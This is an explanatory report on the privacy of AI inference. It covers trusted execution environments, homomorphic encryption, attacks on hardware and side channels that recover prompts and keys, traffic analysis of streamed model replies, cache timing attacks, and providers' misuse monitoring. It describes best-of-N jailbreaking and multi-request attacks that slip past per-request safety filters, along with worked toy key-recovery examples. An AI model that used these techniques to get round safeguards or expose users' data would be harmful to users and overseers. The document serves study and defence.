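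Zama also concedes that it leaves the model's weights in plaintext. Encrypting them as well as the user's data would make the computation even slower, because multiplying two ciphertexts takes orders of magnitude longer than multiplying a ciphertext by an ordinary number. The weights therefore have to be on a server the model company trusts, which rules out a server run by the cloud provider. Zama warns that users could learn about the model from its answers, so the company also has to limit their queries.

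In Zama's demonstration, a program classifies the sentiment of a short encrypted message in about 12 seconds. A language model turns the message into numbers before encryption, and only a smaller model runs on the ciphertext. This fits Green's view that the best FHE schemes work only for very small models, which a weak device could run by itself.

The builders reply that a clinic using a large model today cannot choose FHE or MPC, which Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls "expensive, esoteric techniques". The alternative to a flawed TEE is then an ordinary server, which anyone with an administrator's password may be able to read. That is a good reason to use a TEE, but not to give it data that the clinic would otherwise have kept off the cloud.

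### What a provider cannot catch if it cannot look

Anthropic had offered some business customers zero data retention, meaning it stored neither their prompts nor the model's answers. In June 2026 it ended this for its most capable models, the Mythos class, and began requiring 30 days of storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reason: "Some attacks only become visible across multiple requests."

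One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record of them cannot connect later attempts with earlier ones.

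OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, accepts this premise. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters an example, reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question alone could come from a student or an administrator, but together they may be part of a cyberattack.

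Theft of a customer's login details creates a similar problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the company has seen attackers use stolen credentials and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. If a thief used the clinic's account, each request might look normal, and only a change in the pattern of requests would reveal the theft.

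Zero data retention hides less than a TEE or FHE can, because the provider's automated filters still check each request as it arrives, before the provider discards it. If discarding requests makes attacks harder to detect, hiding them from the provider entirely should make detection even harder.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had identified as violating its rules on cyber misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further cases through August 2026. In each case, the company disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also made 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material after matching files against known images, and 2,018 after a classifier flagged new material.

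These figures show that monitoring finds real abuse, but not how much of it a more private system would have missed. A program inside a TEE could compare an image with a list of known ones just as well, but somebody would have to take the image out of the TEE to report it. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent abuse material, and a footnote in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company keeps flagged images for human review even for customers with zero data retention.

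In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected its 30-day rule to pose "real risks to our business success" but called the data "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". This claim deserves some credence because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interests. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular.

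By November 2026 Anthropic had also given up the idea that it must hold the data itself. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers still have to keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but can do so in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. According to *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz), the cloud service runs Anthropic software that occasionally scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds something, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversation. Anthropic gets an alert too, but cannot open the data.

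OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Automated checks examine related conversations together, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet published the technical details, so outsiders could not check that the system worked without anyone at OpenAI reading the content. OpenAI also reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero data retention.

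Both systems restrict access to stored data, but neither by itself hides a prompt from the provider while the model processes it. Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing a way to hide prompts during processing.

A program in a TEE can flag a conversation, but engineers who need to find out why the flag was wrong may have to read the conversation. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists incidents, appeals and software updates as unsolved challenges in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Supporters of confidential computing still see these systems as evidence that privacy and monitoring can coexist. Tetali argues in the same paper that attested hardware can enforce safety checks while giving users stronger guarantees than a written policy. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the governance team at MIRI, an AI safety research institute,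 calls the choice between privacy and verifiability "perhaps a false dichotomy" and suggests enforcing rules on the computation itself.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes two further points in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). A system cannot detect behaviour over time without keeping a record somewhere, and zero data retention moves the work of investigating to the customer without reducing it. A large bank has staff for this, but a small clinic may not. The arrangement also works best when the customer is the victim, as with stolen credentials. If the customer is the attacker, they receive the detailed alert, while the provider has to decide what to do knowing only its category and severity.

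### The questions of fact

The builders, Signal and Green, the supporters of FHE and MPC, and the misuse teams agree on much of how these systems work. They part on questions that evidence can at least partly settle:

1. Can attackers get data out of a TEE, and at what cost? The builders need the answer to be "rarely, and only with great effort", while FHE developers think plaintext on a chip will keep leaking.
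2. How much can an observer learn from the size and timing of encrypted messages?
3. What can users extract through ordinary queries? Zama thinks the model's owner has to limit queries, and Anthropic thinks a provider has to examine many of them together.
4. How often can hostile text take over an agent that has access to private data? If the answer is "often", Whittaker is right that encryption will not save the data.
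5. Who can read the data at either end, and who holds the keys? Green's police officer needs only permission to question the agent, and customers who store their own logs have to protect them.
6. Can anyone check that a hidden computation gave the right answer? Neither attestation nor FHE settles this by itself.
7. What does the extra privacy cost in speed, reliability and missed abuse? Supporters of FHE expect its costs to fall, while the misuse teams fear harm that nobody will be in a position to count.

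## Whether the protected boundary holds

Chip makers promise to protect a virtual machine from the other software on the same computer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, assumes that the hypervisor, the host program that runs the virtual machines, may be malicious. A hypervisor can read and write the host's memory, pause or copy a virtual machine, and decide where in memory its data sits. AMD designed the hardware so that even a hypervisor that abuses these powers cannot read the virtual machine's memory or change it undetected.

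The clinic wants a broader promise that nobody at the cloud provider can read its patients' emails. Some of the provider's staff can physically open the server as well as control its software.

### Why memory encryption leaks

A processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, so anyone who taps the wires between the two sees only ciphertext. But on Intel's and AMD's server processors this encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext (Keysight, 2025).

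Suppose the clinic's virtual machine stores a patient's dose at address A, updates it over three days, and then copies it to address B. The ciphertexts here are invented:

| Day | Address | Dose stored | Ciphertext on the wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | 5 mg | 7F3A |
| Tuesday | A | 50 mg | C201 |
| Wednesday | A | 5 mg | 7F3A |
| Wednesday | B | 5 mg | 19E8 |

An observer cannot decrypt any of these, but can see that Wednesday's ciphertext at address A matches Monday's, so the dose has returned to Monday's value. An observer who knows from another source that Monday's dose was 5 mg therefore learns that Wednesday's was too. With enough known values, the observer can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts at address A to doses. That dictionary would not work for address B, because the processor includes the address in the encryption.

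Mixing a fresh random number into every encryption would prevent this, because repeated values would no longer look alike. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, calls deterministic encryption a step back from Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers. Intel accepted it to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB.

A dictionary works best on data with few possible values, such as doses. It works much less well on the text of an email, which rarely repeats exactly in the same place. It can work on a cryptographic key, even though the key looks like random data, because programs often use their secrets in small pieces that each have few possible values.

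The signing program that Chuang and colleagues attacked splits a secret number into pieces, fills a table with one entry for every possible value of a piece, and then looks up the entry for each piece. If each piece had four bits, the table would have 16 entries. An observer who recorded the ciphertexts while the program filled the table could recognise which entry the program fetched in each later lookup, and would learn four bits each time. A 256-bit number would take 64 lookups.

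The program picks a new secret number for every signature, but learning one of them is enough to recover the permanent signing key. In the signature scheme ECDSA, the published number s satisfies

s = (z + r × d) / k

where z is a fingerprint of the message, r is another published number, k is the fresh secret number and d is the signing key. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Suppose that prime is 101, and that z = 10, r = 3 and s = 33. An observer who learns that k = 4 computes 33 × 4 = 132, which leaves 31. Subtracting 10 gives 21, and dividing by 3 gives the key, 7.

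### TEE.fail

In October 2025 Chuang and colleagues built the hardware for this attack for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Their device, called an interposer, sits between a memory module and the motherboard and copies the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The attacker also has to control the host's operating system to steer the right data through the tapped memory module. A cloud provider has both this control and physical access to the machine.

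The researchers attacked an Intel machine that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. They extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys, and could then sign reports for both of Intel's TEEs, SGX and TDX, about programs running with no protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. This shows that secrets inside AMD's boundary leak in the same way, although the researchers did not extract AMD's attestation key and so did not forge AMD reports. These processors had a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext but does not stop an attacker from reading it off the wires to memory.

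A forged report would defeat most of the steps that protect the clinic. The clinic's software would receive a report with a valid Intel signature and all the expected hashes, and would encrypt the patient's email to the public key in the report. The matching private key would be in ordinary memory, where the attacker could read it. The model company's key server would also accept the report and release the key to the weights, even if the company had configured the server perfectly. The attacker would not have to tap the machine the clinic had used before, because they could use a key from one tapped machine to sign reports about others. Only a verifier that also checked which machine had signed the report would detect the forgery.

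Chuang and colleagues defeated NVIDIA's attestation without tapping a GPU. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as if it were their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running a language-model interface outside any TEE. The processor's TEE should have ensured that the report came from a GPU in the same machine, but it failed to do so. Intel advises checking both devices because GPU attestation depends on the processor's TEE in this way.

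Protecting the attestation key better would not be enough. The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its data private. They took a private key from a Secret program's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network, without using Intel's attestation key.

Researchers had published two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, the month before TEE.fail. Both work on the older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. WireTap used a passive tap costing about $1,000 to build a ciphertext dictionary and extract an SGX attestation key. Battering RAM used a device that KU Leuven, where part of the team works, prices at under 50 euros. The device secretly redirected memory addresses so that the attacker could read and change protected data.

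### Recovering prompts without touching the hardware

An intruder who takes over the host remotely cannot attach hardware to it, but can still watch how the virtual machine uses memory. The host manages memory in pages, usually 4 KB each. It can block a page and be notified when the virtual machine tries to use it. This shows the intruder which page the program tried to use, although the intruder cannot read what the page contains.

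The memory locations a program reads can reveal a prompt's text, even without the contents. Before a language model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each one in a table. Different tokens are stored in different places, so the order of the lookups reveals the text. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues used this to recover prompts from an Intel TDX virtual machine. They combined page blocking with measurements of the processor's cache, which narrowed the location of each lookup to 64 bytes.

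The researchers tested the attack on 500 one-sentence questions, using another language model to clean up the recovered text. For each question, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn the recovered text into the original, and divided by the length of the longer text. Subtracting this from 1 gives a similarity score, which averaged 91.5% for the model Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. In a 40-character question, 91.5% means three or four wrong characters. The attack recovered 287 of the 500 questions perfectly from Llama and 316 from Gemma.

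In a second test, the researchers generated 500 fictitious user profiles and counted only exact matches. The attack recovered US Social Security numbers in 90.8% of cases with Llama and 99.8% with Gemma, and complete credit card details in 79.2% and 93.6% respectively.

The host first has to find the tokenizer's table in memory, which took about six hours of sending its own prompts and watching the result. It must repeat this only when the program restarts. The host also needs to know the model's vocabulary, but many private models are adapted from public ones and keep the same vocabulary. All the tests ran small models entirely on the processor. Hornetz and colleagues argue that moving the model to a GPU would not help, because the tokenizer normally stays on the processor. If so, the clinic's assistant could be vulnerable even though its model runs on GPUs.

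In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) recovered both prompts and replies by watching which of the model's weights were fetched. Many of a model's neurons output zero for any given token, and some software saves time by not fetching the weights that would be multiplied by those zeros, so the weights it does fetch depend on the text. In the models they tested, these weights take up 6 or 8 KB per neuron, more than a memory page, so a malicious host can tell whether a particular neuron was active.

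The host learns only one bit per neuron for each token. Fifteen neurons give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns, just enough in principle to tell apart the 32,000 tokens in the smallest vocabulary tested. In practice, different tokens can produce the same pattern, so the attacker runs a copy of the model on the text recovered so far to rank the likely next tokens. After "take one tablet every", the model might rank "day" first and "morning" second. If the observed pattern fits "morning" but not "day", the attacker picks "morning".

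Jo and colleagues achieved BLEU scores above 0.95 on all five models and all five sets of text by watching 100 neurons. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, and a score of 1 means a perfect match. The attack slowed the model by 3.7 to 7.2%, which a user would be unlikely to notice. Watching every neuron in the model's first layer slowed it by 33 to 114%.

When the attack fails, it tends to produce plausible text. In one example with only 40 neurons, it turned "19 April 1984" into "19 April 2001". A thief reading the clinic's emails this way might recover almost every word correctly but get a dose wrong.

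The attack has three important conditions:

- The model runs at least partly on the processor. The main tests used no GPU for the victim's model.
- The software skips inactive neurons. Jo and colleagues used a program called PowerInfer, and had to modify it for two of the models, which do not naturally have many inactive neurons.
- The attacker has the weights of the base model. Secret fine-tuning gives little protection: with 200 neurons, four of the five models still scored at least 0.98.

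With half of each layer's neurons on a GPU, where the host could not observe them, SparSEEty still recovered the text perfectly from three models, but its score on a fourth, OPT-6.7b, fell to 0.03. Running the whole model on GPUs would defeat the attack. The clinic's assistant, which has secret weights and runs on GPUs, is therefore much less exposed than a small open model on a rented processor.

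Software can close both leaks. In response to *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says developers can prevent the tokenizer attack by following its advice on side channels. AMD considers the techniques known and outside its threat model, and likewise advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer that avoids such accesses, with a slowdown they consider acceptable. *OTRO* (2026) proposes another that uses oblivious RAM, which rearranges data so that the memory locations a program reads don't reveal what it is looking up. The simplest remedy for SparSEEty is to stop skipping neurons, but skipping them can make a model up to twice as fast.

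The clinic would still have to find out whether its provider has done any of this. Attestation identifies the tokenizer that is running, but someone has to examine the code to know whether it leaks. Network traffic and other customers on the same hardware raise further problems. *PAGE404* (2026), for instance, reports leaks between customers sharing an NVIDIA GH200 chip, in tests that did not use the chip's confidential mode.

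### Forging AMD's reports with software

Vendors can exclude physical attacks and side channels from what they promise, but those exclusions do not cover every attack. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, forged AMD attestation reports using only software.

The attack targeted the protection against old firmware. AMD's processors contain a small security processor that signs attestation reports, and AMD updates its firmware when someone finds a flaw. A malicious operator might reinstall a flawed version and claim to be running the latest one. To prevent this, AMD gives each version a different signing key, which it derives by repeatedly hashing a secret seed in the chip. Hashing is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.

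Suppose there are only four versions. The chip hashes the seed once for version 4, twice for version 3, three times for version 2 and four times for version 1. An attacker who breaks into version 1 finds a value hashed four times, and cannot work back to the value for version 4. But an attacker who gets the seed can calculate the keys for all four versions.

Shen and Qin got the seed from Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They used a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. They then found that AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that store the chip's secrets but had not properly blocked writes to them, which was enough to recover the seed. They could then sign a valid report for any firmware version.

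The attacker in this case controls the host's software and can replace its firmware, but never opens the server. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand that kind of attacker. AMD acknowledged the new use of the 2021 flaw and published a security brief. Since Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, customers can avoid it by refusing to send data to Milan processors. Checking that a machine reports current firmware is not enough, because the forged report would also show current firmware.

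The protected boundary on Intel's machines also depends on a large amount of software. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the firmware behind TDX for Google, in collaboration with Intel. They describe the code as encompassing "an entire operating system". The review covered new features such as live migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one computer to another, and the team wrote proof-of-concept exploits as it found bugs. Such reviews strengthen the boundary, but every new feature adds more code to review.

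### Who guards the server

Intel and AMD did not dispute the TEE.fail results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no mitigations. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cites a 2021 paper that already described the limits of its memory encryption. Against someone with physical access, the encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data.

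Schneier on Security answers that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This is wrong about what Intel and AMD promise, since both exclude physical access, but it is much more accurate about what customers think they are buying. The clinic wanted a TEE so that it would not have to trust the cloud provider, but under the chip makers' terms it still has to trust the provider to guard the building.

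How much this matters depends on whom the clinic fears. An intruder on another continent cannot attach an interposer, and an administrator who carelessly copies a server's memory gets only ciphertext. A bribed technician, or a provider that a government has ordered to cooperate, can reach the wires and attach one. The attack's low price matters most for people with this kind of access, because many who can afford $1,000 could not afford equipment costing $170,000.

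Chip makers can fix only part of the problem on existing machines. Intel says that a stronger integrity mode on its more recent server processors adds protection against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM, but this mode does not make the encryption random. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors. They therefore expect attacks on the wires to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

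Customers can instead ask where a machine is and who controls it. Intel suggests that machine owners identify their hardware certificates, so that a verifier can link a report to a known owner. Some blockchain services have begun accepting only machines in known data centres, or only particular processors. A key stolen from a server in somebody's garage would then be useless. But the clinic would again be relying on the cloud provider's physical security and staff.

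Apple goes further in the version of Private Cloud Compute that runs on Google's machines, with a tamper-evident ledger that covers all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. Apple says the ledger is meant to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with or replaces hardware before it goes into use. If verifiers check the ledger, it should also help against forged reports, because a key from an outside machine would not match any listed hardware.

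Apple also requires at least two independent roots of trust for components that an attacker could use to steal user data. A root of trust is the hardware and key on which a chain of signatures ultimately depends. With two from different vendors, an attacker who has extracted Intel's key still has to defeat another company's hardware. If each were compromised in one machine out of a hundred, independently of the other, both would be compromised in one out of ten thousand. But a technician with access to a server could attack both at once, so the real gain is probably smaller.

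Apple responds to the side channels by extending its checks to the host. It treats everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application as software that it must publish and attest. TDXRay and SparSEEty both need a host that runs the attacker's monitoring code, and a host modified to do so should fail the check. Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.

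None of this stops someone from reading the wires on a machine that is in the ledger and running approved software. But TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, so a technician would have to get past Apple's software checks as well as the data centre's guards. A clinic that rents an ordinary confidential virtual machine has no comparable way to check the host.

### How approximate FHE can expose its key

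Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) has no such hardware to tap, because the server never holds the key or the plaintext. The key can still leak through the results. Some FHE schemes give the correct answer only up to a small error, and Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021) that this error can reveal the key.

The toy scheme in the previous section encrypted single bits, and decryption removed the noise by rounding to 0 or 1. Neural networks calculate with decimals, and engineers often encrypt these with a scheme called CKKS, which leaves the noise in the result as a rounding error.

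The clinic uses the same key, 7, and arithmetic modulo 101. To encrypt the number 20, it picks the random number 30 and noise of 1. It computes 7 × 30 + 20 + 1 = 231, which is 29 modulo 101, and sends the pair (30, 29). To decrypt, it subtracts 7 × 30 = 210 from 29 and gets 21 modulo 101, which is close enough to 20 for many purposes.

Now suppose the clinic publishes the 21. The server has the pair (30, 29), so it subtracts 21 from 29 and gets 8. Because the published result includes the noise, 8 is exactly 30 times the key, modulo 101. The only number below 101 that satisfies this is 7, so the server has the key. If the clinic had published the exact answer, 20, the server would have got 9 and calculated the key as 71, which is wrong.

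A real key consists of many numbers, but a real ciphertext also supplies many equations, which a computer can solve quickly. Li and Micciancio recovered keys from four major open-source libraries (HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE) after ordinary calculations such as averages and variances. The attacker only has to see both the ciphertext and the decrypted result, and doesn't need to interfere with the computation.

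A clinic that does not share its decrypted results is therefore safe from this attack. It would be at risk if it published a statistic that the server had calculated under encryption, or sent the provider a strange answer and asked what had gone wrong. The standard definition of security did not cover attackers who see decrypted results. This had seemed harmless for exact schemes, because someone who knows the input and the function can work out the exact answer anyway. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition that covers shared results.

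The usual fix is to add fresh random noise before sharing a result. If the clinic adds 3 and publishes 24, the server gets 5 instead of 8 and computes the wrong key, 17. The added noise has to be large enough to hide the original noise but small enough to leave a useful answer. Li and Micciancio, with Mark Schultz and Jessica Sorrell, worked out in 2022 how much noise is needed.

Library developers adopted this kind of protection, but it is easy to add too little noise. In 2024 Qian Guo, Denis Nabokov, Elias Suvanto and Thomas Johansson attacked OpenFHE, the successor to PALISADE, in a setting where the protection relied on an estimate of average noise instead of the worst case, and recovered the secret key from a single shared result. Planning for the worst case prevents the attack but makes the answers less accurate. A clinic could make that change with a software update, whereas the affected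 Intel processors will encrypt memory deterministically for as long as they are in use.

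## What encrypted traffic and response times reveal

Most of the attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs) required control of the server. Many more people can watch the traffic going in and out of the server, such as the clinic's internet provider, a government that taps the provider's lines, or someone on the same Wi-Fi. They see only ciphertext, but they can measure how large each piece is and when it arrives.

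The ciphers that TLS normally uses can encrypt data of any length without rounding it up. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relationship as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. A file sent in one piece therefore reveals its total size. A language model's reply reveals more, because the model writes one token at a time and most services stream the reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready.

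### From a sentence to packet sizes

Suppose the assistant tells a patient "Your HIV test is negative" and streams one word per packet. Each packet also carries 100 bytes of labels and encryption overhead, and every word after the first includes the space before it.

| Text in the packet | Your | HIV | test | is | negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Packet size in bytes | 104 | 104 | 105 | 103 | 109 |

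An observer who knows the overhead subtracts 100 from each size and gets 4, 4, 5, 3, 9. Both "Your HIV test is positive" and "Your new sofa is arriving" match these numbers. But a medical assistant is unlikely to discuss sofas, and every extra word in a reply rules out more candidates.

In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to write plausible sentences that matched the observed lengths. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports that this attack reconstructed around 27% of replies. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies' applications, responded to the attack by adding a random-length string to each piece of a reply. If the packet with "HIV" carries seven random characters, it measures 111 bytes, and the observer cannot tell how many of those bytes are padding.

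### Whisper Leak

An observer may want to know only the topic of a conversation. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether a classifier could detect questions about the legality of money laundering. They generated 100 phrasings of the question and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the packet sizes and arrival times of the replies, trained classifiers on this data, and tested them on 20 phrasings held back from training.

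Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. If 100 conversations are about money laundering and the classifier flags 50 conversations, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score about 46% here, because 46% of the recorded conversations were about money laundering.

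McDonald and Bar Or state that 17 of the 28 models had an AUPRC above 98%, but their table of results shows only 12 above 98%, with one at 98.0% and four more above 97%. Packet sizes revealed more than timing did. For Mistral Large, the AUPRC was 100.0% with sizes alone and at most 64.3% with timing alone.

They also projected the results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 5 to 20% recall. At those rates, a government could identify some of the people asking about a forbidden topic without wrongly flagging anyone, though it would miss most of them.

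That projection is fragile. For four of the 17 models, precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations (a fifth of 11,716, and a plausible size for the test set) would cause that drop. So "100%" probably means no false alarms in a couple of thousand conversations, which is too few to rule out a rate of one in 5,000. At that rate, an observer with 20% recall who monitored 50,000 unrelated conversations and five about money laundering would catch one of the five and raise ten false alarms. Microsoft cautions that the amount and variety of its data limit these estimates. But the classifiers improved with more training data, and a real observer could combine several conversations from the same person.

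Questions about money laundering are also easier to tell apart from random Quora questions than medical questions are from one another. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task on medical and legal applications and identified the topic with around 90% accuracy. They then tried to recover the text of the conversations. Their attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records many conversations along with their traffic. The attacker then finds the recordings most similar to a victim's traffic, has a language model write a reply that fits the sizes observed in that traffic, and repeatedly revises a guess at the question that prompted it.

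The attack recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average, by a measure that combines characters, phrases and meaning. Zhang and colleagues count a recovery as successful if it is at least 50% similar in meaning to the original. A recovery that counts as successful could therefore reveal a patient's illness to an observer but get the dose wrong.

### What providers have changed

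McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding on each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra bandwidth |
| Batching, five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Injecting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

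These seemingly small reductions matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the main test, Microsoft's copy of GPT-4o mini had an AUPRC of 93.4% but a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall, or more than 40 false alarms for every correct one. This supports Microsoft's judgement that padding on its Azure cloud has removed the practical risk, at least from mass surveillance. Someone who already suspects a particular patient could still learn something from the traffic, because they do not have to search through 10,000 strangers.

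Batching worked better on most other models, but it is not reliable by itself. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack on them still had 100% projected precision at 20% recall.

OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, padding is on by default, but developers can switch it off to save bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe OpenAI's developer interface as unpadded, possibly because they examined it before the change. They studied seven common ways of deploying a model, and only one had full defences.

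### Drafts that give the text away

Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them at once. After "Take one tablet", the small model might draft "every morning with milk". If the large model accepts "every morning with" and replaces "milk" with "food", the service sends four words together. If the first drafted word is wrong, it sends only one. An observer can then tell from packet sizes which parts of the reply were easy to predict. Padding every token to the same length does not hide this, because four padded tokens are still four times as long as one.

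Wei and colleagues tested whether an observer could use these patterns to tell which of 50 medical questions a patient had asked. The observer first ran each question up to 30 times to learn its pattern. Against a system with a small draft model, the attack identified 95.2% of questions when the model's replies varied little, and 63.6% at a more random setting. Random guessing would identify 2%. The accuracy depended heavily on knowing the exact questions in advance, and fell to at most 20% when the researchers rephrased them.

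An earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr used the pauses between packets. Their abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, reports that they could identify a conversation's topic on open-source systems with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell particular messages apart or work out the user's language. Network delays make timing less reliable than packet size. On a server more than 1,500 miles away, which used another drafting method, Wei and colleagues identified 77.6% of questions from packet sizes and 14.4% from timing.

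Some systems draft the next words of a reply by looking up text in a store of earlier conversations. An ordinary customer can watch which words of the reply arrive together, and those words must be in the store. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations by asking the model to continue phrases they had already found.

A provider can hide the patterns completely by padding the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes, which reduces the attack to guessing but multiplies the amount of text sent by 230. A 3,000-byte reply would become about 690 kilobytes, which a clinic's internet connection could easily handle but which would be a real expense for a provider that sends millions of replies. Sending the output of 20 drafting steps together reduced the attack's accuracy against the small-draft system from 49.2% to 11.2%, but the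 reader has to wait about 20 times as long between pieces of text. Turning off speculative decoding would make text generation two to five times slower.

### Sharing a cache with strangers

Before a model replies, it processes every token of the prompt and stores intermediate results in the key-value (KV) cache. If a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the server can reuse those results and reply sooner. Many servers reuse these results across customers, because thousands of prompts may start with the same instructions.

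Suppose the clinic has sent a prompt that begins "Patient: Maria Lopez. Condition: asthma". Another customer who knows the clinic's template and the patient's name sends the same opening with "diabetes", then "epilepsy", then "asthma". The reply to the "asthma" prompt starts sooner because more of that prompt is already in the cache. The attacker doesn't have to tap the network. They can also recover a long secret one piece at a time, which takes far fewer guesses. Ten unknown words with 1,000 candidates each would take at most 10,000 guesses, while guessing all ten at once could take 1,000¹⁰.

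Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, ran three published attacks of this kind on models of different sizes. The percentages below are success rates.

| Attack | What it recovers | DeepSeek-14B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Highest rate with Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird | One token out of 467 candidates | 92.4% | 33.4% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| InputSnatch | A name and a medical condition, from 500 of each | 59.4% | 34.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
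| OptiLeak | One token, from the order in which replies return | 68.8% | 81.8% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

The first two attacks work better on larger models, which take longer to process a prompt and so save more time when they reuse the cache. The tests favoured the attacker because the server handled one request at a time and other customers' traffic did not make the timing differences harder to detect.

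Giving each customer a separate cache stops these attacks almost completely, but the server has to process shared instructions again for every customer. On DeepSeek-14B this increased the typical wait for the first token by 44 to 46%.

Mirage keeps the shared cache and detects guessing by counting how many different continuations each account tries after a sensitive opening. The first continuation gets a normal reply, but a second soon afterwards triggers a delay that makes every reply look as slow as one that did not use the cache. Mirage delays the whole stream by the same amount, because holding back only the first token would release the next few in a burst that an attacker could recognise. It also shuffles the order of replies to simultaneous guesses. The GPU keeps working at full speed. On Llama-3-8B, a harmless first request waited 150 milliseconds, and a request during an attack waited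 418.

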